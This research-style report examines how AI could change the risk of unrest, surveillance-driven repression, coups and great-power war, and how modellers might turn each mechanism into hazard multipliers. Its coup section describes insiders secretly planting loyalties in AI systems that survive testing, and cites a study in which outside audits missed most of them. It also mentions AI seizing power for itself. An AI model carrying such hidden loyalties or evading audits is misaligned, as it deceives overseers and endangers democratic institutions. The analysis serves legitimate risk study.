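In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon warns that AGI could enable "mass subversion", in which individuals, groups or foreign states use persuasive AI to break down trust within a society. He expects more scepticism and division, as social media has already produced in democracies, and considers it fanciful that AI could make a huge majority believe whatever its owner wanted. Distrust of everyone could make people angrier with their government, but it could also stop them from trusting each other enough to organise.

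Experiments show that AI can change opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

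The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but a real campaign first has to get people's attention. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans' exposure to Russia's covert Twitter campaign of 2016, which predated modern chatbots. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

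Online messages can have small effects on behaviour. Bond and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment on 61 million Facebook users and checked a sample against voting records. People who saw a message with pictures of friends who had voted were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. A message with the same effect on protest would bring out 80,000 more people in a country of 20 million adults. Protesting takes more effort than voting and can be dangerous, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

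AI can also weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so they may be more persuasive now. But the experiments give little reason to assume that AI persuasion mostly increases unrest.

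### Structural-demographic theory

The sociologist Jack Goldstone and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin use structural-demographic theory to explain why some decades are much more violent than others. The theory attributes instability to three long-term pressures: falling living standards, too many people competing for a limited number of elite positions, and a state that is short of money and public trust. People who fail to get elite positions matter because they have the education and contacts to lead a revolt.

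Turchin's political stress index multiplies measures of three pressures, so if each rises by 20%, the index rises by 73% (1.2³ = 1.73). AI could raise all three by holding down wages, leaving graduates without the careers they expected, and reducing tax revenue. On this theory, modest increases in all three could be more dangerous than a severe increase in only one.

In 2010 Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev reported that riots and anti-government demonstrations had risen sharply in the countries they checked. A forecast made in advance is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but this is one forecast over one decade, and "growing instability" could describe many outcomes. Unrest also increased in countries for which Turchin had not calculated the index, so a worldwide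 cause such as social media could explain part of the increase.

In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder agree with Turchin that inequality creates political tension, but expect a slower-building problem. In their simpler model, a shrinking share of working-age people pays for a growing number of pensioners. That share falls by about 15 percentage points in China between 2010 and 2050, compared with about four in the United States and two in India and Sweden. They predict a spending crisis in China and social tensions in the other three. They note that scholars disagree about what caused the rise of populism, which Turchin treats as a symptom of competition among elites.

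The two models can imply opposite effects of AI. If AI replaces current workers, it reduces wages and raises Turchin's index. If it does the work of people who have retired, it could raise output and tax revenue just when China needs them. Turchin's index is not a probability, so a modeller using it would have to estimate how often high values led to unrest. It is safer to link wages, graduate unemployment and public debt separately to the hazard, and to leave out the index so that they aren't counted twice.

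### Could AI pay for peace at home?

AI could also make a country rich enough to compensate everyone it makes poorer. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI raises income to 110 but cuts the workers' share from 60% to 50%, so each group receives 55. Workers lose 5 and owners gain 15. A tax of one third of the owners' gain could cover the workers' loss. Colantone says in a Bocconi University article that firms that adopt robots are successful and produce resources for redistribution, unlike the industries that foreign competition has destroyed.

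The European evidence supports this if governments spend the money. Ponticelli and Voth found that tax increases had little effect on unrest, so taxing AI profits should not cause much. Their model predicts about 0.1 unrest events per 10 million people when a country's economy shrinks by 2% and its government cuts spending by 1% of national income. The figure rises to 0.7 if the spending cut is 10% of national income instead, but only to 0.27 if the spending cut stays at 1% and the economy shrinks by 10%. Growth alone may therefore prevent less unrest than growth that pays for public spending. In a post for the London School of Economics, the Swing researchers likewise recommend safety nets and other jobs over slowing the technology down.

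Countries that import AI may not be able to tax the profits from it. If an American company's software replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, much of the owners' gain would be in another country. The timing of support also matters. England already had poor relief in 1830, but it was under strain when the riots began.

Money also can't replace everything that people get from work. In Jacobs's survey, most workers said they would give up their jobs in return for their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The offer was hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Jacobs argues that basic incomes may be necessary but not sufficient. However, people who miss their colleagues are less likely to turn violent than people who can't buy food. A scenario with generous transfers should therefore reduce the effect of job losses on the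 hazard of unrest without removing it.

### Do leaders start wars to distract from unrest?

Unrest could also lead to war if leaders attacked another country to unite their own people, which scholars call diversionary war. The usual example is Argentina, where unions held a large protest against the military government on 30 March 1982, and the government invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April. Its leader lost power within days of Argentina's surrender.

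The government had begun planning the invasion months before the protest, which weakens the example. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined this war and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus and found little support for the theory in either, though both should suit it well. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, even found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose. A government that needs its army to control the streets may not want to send it abroad. In an earlier study, Fravel found that China had often made concessions in border disputes when it faced trouble at home.

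Some researchers do find a link under narrower conditions. Tir (2010), in *Territorial Diversion*, argues that leaders in trouble gain most from disputes over land, because people care strongly about it, and finds some evidence that such leaders start more territorial disputes. Unrest can also lead another country to attack. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, after the revolution of the previous year had weakened Iran's army.

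Even if unrest makes interstate war more likely, it would add little to the total risk. Suppose major unrest occurs in 10% of years and raises the hazard of interstate conflict by 20% in those years. The average increase across all years is then 2%, or 4% if AI doubles the frequency of unrest. A modeller can leave this link out of the main scenario and test it separately, using hazard multipliers both above and below 1.

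## How AI could help governments suppress unrest or help plotters seize power

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Even so, around 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, and the police and soldiers waiting there did not attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI could let a government watch its people with far fewer staff, and perhaps send out forces that would not hesitate to attack protesters. The same tools could help a small group seize power.

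### Why rulers need people to obey

A ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. Elected governments also depend on obedience, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the example of Chile, where Salvador Allende's coalition raised its vote to 44% six months before the 1973 coup, yet Allende could do little once the military turned against him.

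Whether soldiers can stop a crackdown by refusing orders depends on how many refuse, and a single refusal may achieve nothing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government sent the army in without him. As an invented example, if a crackdown needs at least eight of ten units to obey, and each independently obeys with a probability of 0.7, it succeeds 38% of the time. If machines that always obey replace five of the units, only three of the other five have to obey, and the crackdown succeeds 84% of the time. A government could therefore depend much less on its soldiers without automating the whole army.

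This calculation assumes that the units decide independently, but soldiers watch each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on Naunihal Singh's research, which treats coups as coordination problems in which units are more willing to comply when they see signs that one side is in control. Seeing machines obey one side could therefore lead wavering soldiers to obey it too.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI makes the state more capable but leaves its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Even if automation removes the threat from military officers, the ruler may have to worry about whoever can update the software. The ruler could use several independent systems, much as earlier rulers built rival armed units to guard against coups, but this helps only if no single group of insiders can disable all of them.

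Robots are a long way from replacing an army. Surveillance is already in wide use, and researchers have measured its effects.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In the most detailed study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They compared quarterly purchases and unrest across prefectures, the level of local government below the province.

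One standard deviation more unrest in a prefecture (about 18 events) led its security agencies to buy 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when the researchers used only unrest that they could predict from the weather, which is unrelated to local officials' plans. The agencies also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer police, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

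It is harder to tell whether the AI worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. When there is unrest somewhere in China, certain local weather makes it more likely to break out in a given prefecture. The researchers checked whether such weather had less effect where the police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the extra unrest events that such weather brought by about a quarter.

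Cameras alone made no difference. According to the paper, a larger combined stock of cameras and AI halved the effect of the weather, though the coefficients in its main version imply a reduction of about 60%.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The stock of AI, unlike the weather, isn't random, so something else about the places that bought it could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues tested several possibilities and found no clear effect from a history of unrest or from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. They also had to rely on news reports from a country that censors its press. They reply that censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how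 sensitive they are.

They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their result describes how people responded to one kind of trigger within a quarter, so a modeller shouldn't read it as a 25% fall in all unrest. In a model that multiplies grievance, the ability to organise and a trigger, it supports multiplying the last step by about 0.75, with a range from 0.5 to 1.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer study presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the distinction between cameras and recognition. It used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial-recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves reduced protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets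 away. The effects probably differ because cameras make people careful about where they gather, whereas recognition lets police find the organisers beforehand. The link across cities is only a correlation, but a simple comparison could understate AI's effect, since unrest leads police to buy it.

### Surveillance in other autocracies

Chinese firms sell these systems abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest, and that their institutions tend to decline at the same time. The researchers wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that they think governments that want more control both buy AI and weaken elections, and that they did not see AI as the cause of the decline. They also found suggestive evidence that heavy importers were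 less likely than their peers to become mature democracies.

Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on such systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the research behind this figure, told CIVICUS, a civil society alliance, that governments were using the systems to monitor dissent. Russian police reportedly used Moscow's facial-recognition network to track and detain protesters in 2021, according to the Journal of Democracy. Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and shone lasers at cameras in 2019, but police reportedly still used AI to identify some of them.

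Language models extend automated surveillance from faces to text, which once took many people to read. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for using ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. Their users also had ChatGPT analyse screenshots of announcements for protests about Uyghur rights.

A government can buy a system without being able to use it. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that China added digital tools to a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A country without that network might get a smaller reduction than the quarter seen in China. But such a country also starts with less control, so Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to make the most difference in countries that are partly democratic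 and becoming less so.

They doubt that AI has given established autocracies total control. In 2022, protests against China's COVID restrictions grew over several months despite heavy surveillance and censorship. In the final "white paper" protests, crowds directly criticised the national leadership, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. People are still angry about unpaid wages and demolished homes after censors delete their posts. People who know they are being watched may also trust the government less.

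Autocrats, however, have more to fear from insiders than from crowds. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI that reads officers' messages could therefore stabilize a regime more than AI that scans crowds. A model for autocracies needs separate multipliers for unrest and coups. The coup multiplier could be above 1 if the people who run the surveillance system turn on the ruler.

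### Surveillance in democracies

Democratic governments use many of the same tools. British police scanned faces in real time on the day of King Charles's coronation in 2023, when they also cracked down on peaceful protests. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* describes such cases as part of a pattern in which authorities introduce the technology for one purpose and then use it for others. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of six AI systems from both kinds of country, notes that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance. According to Tech Policy Press, one of the six is a private American company's network of cameras that read number plates.

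US immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan faces and search government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) reported that agents were also identifying protesters and activists. The Minnesota campaign took thousands of agents and led to about 4,000 arrests, so AI added to human force there rather than replacing it.

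No study like *AI-tocracy* shows whether such tools reduce protest in democracies. The large "No Kings" protests happened while American agents were using facial recognition, which suggests any deterrent effect was limited. Courts, elections and a free press can restrict surveillance, and people who object to it can campaign openly, so surveillance may create a grievance as well as discourage protest. A multiplier of 1, meaning no effect, is a reasonable starting point, with values above and below 1 as tests.

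The greater danger in a democracy may come from an elected leader who gradually removes limits on executive power. Research cited in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* finds that democracies now decline this way more often than through classic coups. Such a leader still needs prosecutors to bring unjustified charges and officials to ignore court orders. If AI did their work, the leader would no longer depend on people who might refuse.

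### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take this reasoning furthest in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which argues that AI more capable than humans could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. Coup plotters have so far needed many helpers, any of whom could expose the plot. AI could replace them in three ways.

A head of government or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The systems would have to be able to do the work, and everyone else would have to allow the replacement. Legislators would see it in the budget and generals would see their own posts disappear, so the process would be slow and visible unless a war or an arms race gave the leader an excuse to hurry. Davidson et al. recommend that governments set rules for their use of advanced AI and buy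 critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Hidden loyalties would avoid that resistance. Somebody inside an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, and the systems would serve the government normally until the coup. The plotter would have to interfere with training without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty would have to survive testing and later updates. Hiding the interference gets easier as AI does more of the development work, because fewer people see each step. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with deliberately planted loyalties and found that outside audits missed most of them, while checks on the training data were much more reliable.

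Finally, plotters could seize power through exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's next model. They could have better strategic advice and more capacity for cyberattacks than the government trying to stop them. They would need a large lead in AI that lasted long enough for them to gain control of a country. The three-month gap between the best open and closed public models is evidence against such a lead, but these plotters would be using an unreleased model.

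A plotter would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that giving AI the means to take over a country, while leaving few people to control it, makes it easier for AI with other aims to take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not make a reckless plotter's attempt any less dangerous.

Holding power is harder than seizing it. In Germany in 1920, the leaders of the Kapp Putsch occupied Berlin, but civil servants would not cooperate, a general strike shut down the city, and the plotters gave up within days. Plotters today would face the same problem unless AI could also run the offices, banks and power stations. The risk of an AI-enabled coup therefore depends on how far automation has spread through the economy, and a scenario can keep that risk near zero until AI can run these institutions. Nobody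 has attempted such a coup, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency.

Past coup rates are a poor guide to the risk of AI-enabled power seizures because they count only attempts by the state's own elite to remove the chief executive. That excludes a president who uses loyal AI to cancel elections, since no chief executive is removed, and a company founder who seizes power, since the founder is not part of the state's elite. Multiplying the historical coup rate by a factor for AI would miss both cases, so a scenario model needs a separate hazard rate for them.

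### How AI could make rulers more accountable

AI can also help people watch their government. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that searched Congress members' expense claims for suspicious spending. The researchers who mapped China's cameras used computer vision, the same general technology that police use with those cameras. Surveillance systems can also leak information about how governments use them. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* reports that an unsecured police database in China revealed how police combine facial recognition with personal data to monitor foreigners.

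The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) also welcomes open-weight models because people under any government can run them privately. An activist could translate a document or analyse leaked records without sending them to a company that might inform the police. Police can download the same models, though, and they have more data and computers.

AI in government could be harder to misuse than human staff if it kept a record of every order and refused illegal ones. A soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear for a career or family, and a machine has no such fear. Automation could lower the risk of a coup if courts and legislatures can inspect and enforce the rules that define which orders the AI treats as illegal. But if the ruler can rewrite those rules overnight, replacing staff with AI removes the last people who could refuse an illegal order.

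AI-assisted accountability helps most where officials face consequences for what is exposed. Evidence of corruption can lead voters in a democracy to remove a politician, but an autocrat may arrest whoever published it. The multiplier should therefore depend on the form of government.

### When quiet does not mean contentment

Recorded protests can fall because people are content or afraid, or because censors have hidden the evidence. Martin Beraja told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that autocracies may "end up looking less violent" because they can discourage unrest before it starts.

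It is hard to tell from China's recent figures whether censorship reduces protests or only hides them from outsiders. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. In the second quarter of 2026, Freedom House counted only 846, 45% fewer than a year earlier. But in February the government had ordered social media platforms to suppress content that "incites negative feelings", and posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok, fell by about half. Much of the drop in the count is probably due to protests becoming harder for outsiders to see. The rise in 2025 is also uncertain, because another censorship campaign in early 2024 may have lowered that year's count.

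Repression itself is just as hard to count. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, model a government that decides whether to repress activists and whether to hide it. When repression becomes easier to hide, the government represses more but does less of it in public, so it appears more tolerant. And when activists expect repression and stay at home, there is nothing to record. Titova and colleagues use opinion surveys to correct for this in Russia, and estimate that total repression was close to its maximum throughout 2020–2025, although the visible part rose. AI that quietly picked out organisers could make repression easier to hide.

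A model can keep these possibilities apart by calculating recorded unrest as:

h × g × (1 − s) × v

Here h is the baseline hazard, g is grievance relative to the baseline, s is the share of unrest that repression prevents, and v is the share of the remaining unrest that becomes visible. Suppose grievance doubles, surveillance prevents a quarter of unrest, and censorship hides half of what remains. Recorded unrest then falls by 25% (2 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.75), while actual unrest rises by 50% (2 × 0.75 = 1.5). A model that inferred well-being from recorded unrest would wrongly show it improving.

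Suppression may also replace frequent small disturbances with rare large ones. Suppose a country has a 20% yearly chance of a small disturbance that kills 10 people and a 0.5% chance of an uprising that kills 5,000. Its expected deaths are 27 a year. If surveillance cuts the chance of a small disturbance to 5% but suppressed anger raises the chance of an uprising to 1%, the country will look much calmer, yet expected deaths will rise to about 50 a year.

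The evidence for this trade-off is thin. East Germany fits it, because it went from apparent calm to collapse within months. A government can also learn from small protests what is wrong while it is still easy to fix, and it loses that warning if it prevents them. But large uprisings usually start small, so police who find organisers early might prevent both small and large ones. *AI-tocracy* can't settle this, because its seven years of data contain too few uprisings. A modeller should run one version in which surveillance lowers the hazard of both small and large disturbances, and another in which it lowers the hazard of small ones but raises that of large ones.

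In the second version, grievance has to carry over from year to year. Suppose each year adds 10 points of grievance. In one country, protests win concessions that remove 8 points a year, while in another, repression limits that relief to 2. After ten years the first country has 20 points and the second has 80. The difference stays hidden until repression fails, perhaps because the leader dies or the police stop obeying, so the model should give repression its own yearly chance of failing. A minor event can then trigger unrest. Freedom House has recorded at least 28 cases in China since 2024 in which hundreds of people protested over one person's death or suffering.

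Grievance is hard to measure in a country where people fear the police, because they may lie to pollsters. Unpaid wages, food prices and unemployment are more reliable inputs, unless the government has falsified the figures.

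## Turning the mechanisms into scenario parameters

Fear of a rival's AGI, false intelligence reports, job losses and better surveillance could each change the hazard of war or unrest, but researchers have measured very few of these effects. A modeller still has to give each one a multiplier, even if it is 1, meaning no effect. The modeller first chooses what differs between scenarios, then decides how each mechanism responds to those differences, and finally applies its multiplier to the baseline hazard in the years when the mechanism operates.

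### Choosing what differs between scenarios

Four variables cover most of the mechanisms:

- Speed: the year in which AI reaches a stated ability, such as replacing the best human AI researchers.
- Concentration: how many states or companies have the best AI, and how far ahead of the rest they are.
- Diffusion: how long others take to put the same AI to use in armies, police forces and workplaces.
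- Cooperation: whether rivals make agreements about AI and can check that the other side keeps them.

Each variable needs a unit. "Fast progress" is vague, but "AGI in 2029, with a lead of three months" helps a modeller judge how suddenly power might shift. Concentration and diffusion are easy to confuse, but a state can be three months behind in building AI and ten years behind in using it.

RAND's eight scenarios for AGI start from whether development is centralised or decentralised, and then vary other assumptions. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when it will arrive. Hazards based on such a framework apply only if AGI arrives, so calculating an overall probability of war requires a separate estimate of the chance that it will.

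Three levels for each variable give 81 possible scenarios, too many to explain to a reader. Some make little sense, such as one in which a state keeps a large lead for decades while its AI spreads everywhere within a year. Four or five contrasting scenarios are usually enough.

The direction of an effect can also be uncertain. The collection by Kreps and colleagues, for example, includes disagreement about whether speed raises or lowers the risk of conflict, so the modeller should run a fast scenario under each assumption.

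### Size and timing

Suppose the baseline hazard of great-power war is 0.5% a year, an invented figure that gives a 14% chance of war over thirty years. If AI triples the hazard for all thirty years, the chance rises to 36%. If it triples the hazard for only ten years, the chance is 22%, the same as if it had raised the hazard by two thirds for all thirty. Modellers therefore need to justify how long the multiplier applies as well as its size, rather than making it permanent by default.

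The 22% is the same whichever ten years are dangerous, but the timing affects well-being because an early war leaves more years for its effects to last.

Several mechanisms can apply at once. The multipliers in this table are also invented:

| Mechanism | Multiplier | Years |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors and less time to check warnings | 1.25 | 1–30 |
| Fear that a rival will soon have AGI | 2 | 6–10 |
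| AI that helps rivals verify agreements | 0.8 | 11–30 |

Multiplying them gives 1.25 for the first five years, 2.5 for the next five and 1 for the last twenty. The yearly hazard is therefore 0.625%, then 1.25%, then 0.5%, and the chance of war over thirty years is 18%. In a scenario without cooperation, rivals might have no way to verify agreements and the fear might last until year 15, which would raise the chance to 22%.

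This calculation assumes that each mechanism has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. That may be wrong in years 6–10, because a government that already fears a rival is more likely to believe a false warning about that rival. The modeller could use 3 instead of 2.5 for those years and see whether the result changes much.

Simple multiplication can give probabilities above 100% for common events. For example, tripling a 40% yearly hazard of unrest gives 120%. The formula 1 − (1 − h)^m, where h is the baseline hazard and m the multiplier, avoids this and gives 78%. For a hazard of 0.5%, it gives 1.49%, almost the same as the 1.5% from simple multiplication.

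Only a few of the effect sizes can be based on measurements. The study of facial recognition in China supports a multiplier of about 0.75 for the trigger of unrest, and parishes with threshing machines had roughly twice as many riots as those without. For most other mechanisms, the modeller has to choose a size, and a short list of standard sizes makes these choices easier to compare. For example, 1.2 could represent a small increase, 1.5 a moderate one and 3 a large one. Their reciprocals (0.83, 0.67 and 0.33) would represent reductions of the same strength.

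Working backwards from the result also helps. To raise the thirty-year chance of war from 14% to 25%, AI would have to multiply the hazard by 1.9 for the whole period. People who can't estimate the multiplier may still have a view on whether it could be that high.

Uncertainty about a multiplier raises the average risk even when the uncertainty seems balanced. If AI is equally likely to triple the hazard or cut it to a third, the thirty-year chance is 36% in the first case and 5% in the second. The average is about 21%, above the 14% that a multiplier of 1 would give.

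### How a small war becomes a great-power war

Multiplying the hazard of great-power war directly hides the steps that lead to it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break one route into parts. They start with smaller conflicts, which include civil wars, proxy wars and wars between minor states. Their first formula multiplies four quantities:

rate of smaller conflicts × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

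Involvement is the probability that great powers join a smaller conflict on opposing sides, for instance by sending weapons or advisers. Escalation is the probability that their involvement creates pressure for a direct clash. De-escalation is the probability that they contain that pressure.

For illustration, suppose great powers become involved in 40% of smaller conflicts, 10% of those escalate, and diplomacy contains 95% of the escalations. The chance that a given small conflict leads to a great-power war is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.2%. If diplomacy contains only 85% of the escalations, the chance rises to 0.6%, because the failure rate triples from 5% to 15%. Even AI effects that change the success rate of crisis diplomacy by a few percentage points therefore deserve attention.

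The first term, the rate at which relevant conflicts begin, converts these figures into a yearly hazard. If two such conflicts begin each year, the hazard rises from about 0.4% to 1.2%. Kempkey and colleagues call the whole product the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. But because the product already includes the rate, it is the expected number of great-power wars per year, and a modeller who multiplied it by the number of smaller wars would count those smaller wars twice.

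History gives only loose guidance on the other terms. Depending on the study, states have honoured between 23% and 30% of all their alliance obligations, but about 75% of specific military commitments. In 58 cases where a great power had committed to defend an ally, the adversary still escalated 41.4% of the time. Neither measure matches the terms exactly, because a great power can arm one side without any treaty, and an adversary that attacks an ally has not necessarily gone to war with the ally's protector.

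A modeller can check the whole chain against the Cold War, which included dozens of proxy wars, none of which led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to successful crisis management, since pressure to escalate was often high. If there were forty such wars, the chance that none would lead to a great-power war is 92% with the 0.2% figure and 79% with the 0.6% figure. The modeller therefore can't tell from this record whether de-escalation worked 95% or 85% of the time.

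The zero also depends on which countries count as great powers. If a modeller counts China as one in 1950, the Korean War qualifies and the count rises to one case in forty, or 2.5%, which is about twelve times the lower figure. The modeller has to use the same definition here as in the baseline hazard.

The second formula covers small wars that make great powers more hostile without drawing them into the same fight. It multiplies the normal rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war and by an "instability effect", which is a hazard multiplier. If a great-power crisis begins in 10% of years and 4% of crises lead to war, the hazard is 0.4% a year, and an instability effect of 1.25 raises it to 0.5%.

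Many small wars could raise the general level of danger even if each had almost no chance of escalating. During the war in Ukraine, for example, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have exchanged battlefield lessons and drone technology, which may speed up an arms race elsewhere. In the Sahel, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russia.

The two formulas can be added together, but the crisis rate in the second must leave out crises that began as proxy wars, because the first formula already covers them. Kempkey and colleagues suggest calibrating the rate with earlier research on crises, including a database of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. That database does not separate crises that began as proxy wars from the rest, so the modeller would have to remove them by hand.

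### Why they give directions and not sizes

Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI is likely to increase great powers' involvement and the pressure to escalate, and somewhat likely to weaken de-escalation, but they don't say by how much. Their wording comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75%. The scale was designed for events that either happen or don't, so "likely" here describes the probability that the escalation rate will rise at all, even by 1%.

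Kempkey and colleagues are also cautious because every effect depends on capable AI reaching smaller states and armed groups, and they do not forecast when that will happen. The evidence also conflicts. AI could increase involvement by making it cheaper and easier to support a proxy secretly, but secrecy also lets great powers avoid a public confrontation. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the wider confrontation with NATO came after it abandoned that approach in 2022. Kempkey and colleagues thought that even a rough formula for the risk that people lose control of AI during a war would give false precision.

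A modeller can use these judgements to set how often a change occurs across runs. If escalation is "likely" to rise, the modeller can raise it in about two thirds of the runs and leave it unchanged or lower it in the rest. The size of the rise is still the modeller's assumption. Turning "highly likely" into a large multiplier and "somewhat likely" into a small one would confuse how sure the researchers are with how large a change they expect.

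### Asking experts

Expert elicitation can supply parameter values that can't be estimated from history. Experts usually estimate the probability of precisely defined events, read each other's reasons, and revise their estimates, which are then combined. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 4% among forecasters with strong records and 8% among nuclear experts. These correspond to yearly hazards of about 0.05% and 0.1%, and the twofold gap is a reasonable minimum for the uncertainty.

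People find it hard to estimate a multiplier directly, so it is better to ask them for the hazard in two scenarios that differ only in AI and then divide. An expert who says 0.4% a year without AGI and 1% with it implies a multiplier of 2.5. Breaking the question into steps, as Delaney did for the deterrence of AI projects, also shows which step people disagree about. But nobody can check an answer about a scenario that never happens, so even good forecasters get little practice at this kind of question.

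### Game theory and race simulations

Game theory can be used to predict what rational states would do given certain rewards and risks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AGI or conflict between great powers.

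A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the gain is 2.4. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 3, neither country benefits from accelerating alone, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. The countries then have a coordination problem, which credible ways of checking on each other could solve.

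Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. If countries stick to one pace, both stay at the baseline as long as:

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is what a country earns in the meantime if both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With c = 1 and p = 0.9, holding back has to earn at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone. If AGI is closer, with p = 0.5, holding back has to earn at least 1.4 more. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

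Under their own formula, this holds only when the prize outweighs the danger. With c = 3, the left side is negative and becomes more negative as AGI gets closer, which makes cooperation easier. Short timelines could therefore push states towards racing or restraint, depending on how dangerous their leaders think AGI is. A scenario that assumes fast progress should also include an assumption about this belief.

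Root reaches a different result on repeated play. In Root's first game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Repeated rounds make the rivalry worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that accumulate. Both analyses come from RAND and begin with a prisoner's dilemma, so their disagreement shows how much the result depends on the details of the game.

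Neither game can supply a yearly hazard of war. Abraham and colleagues combine war with every other disaster in c and assume that the two countries face the same payoffs and know them. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker while acknowledging that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. Games are more useful for setting the cooperation variable. For example, a scenario could begin with a race and switch to cooperation after an accident convinces both governments that c is high.

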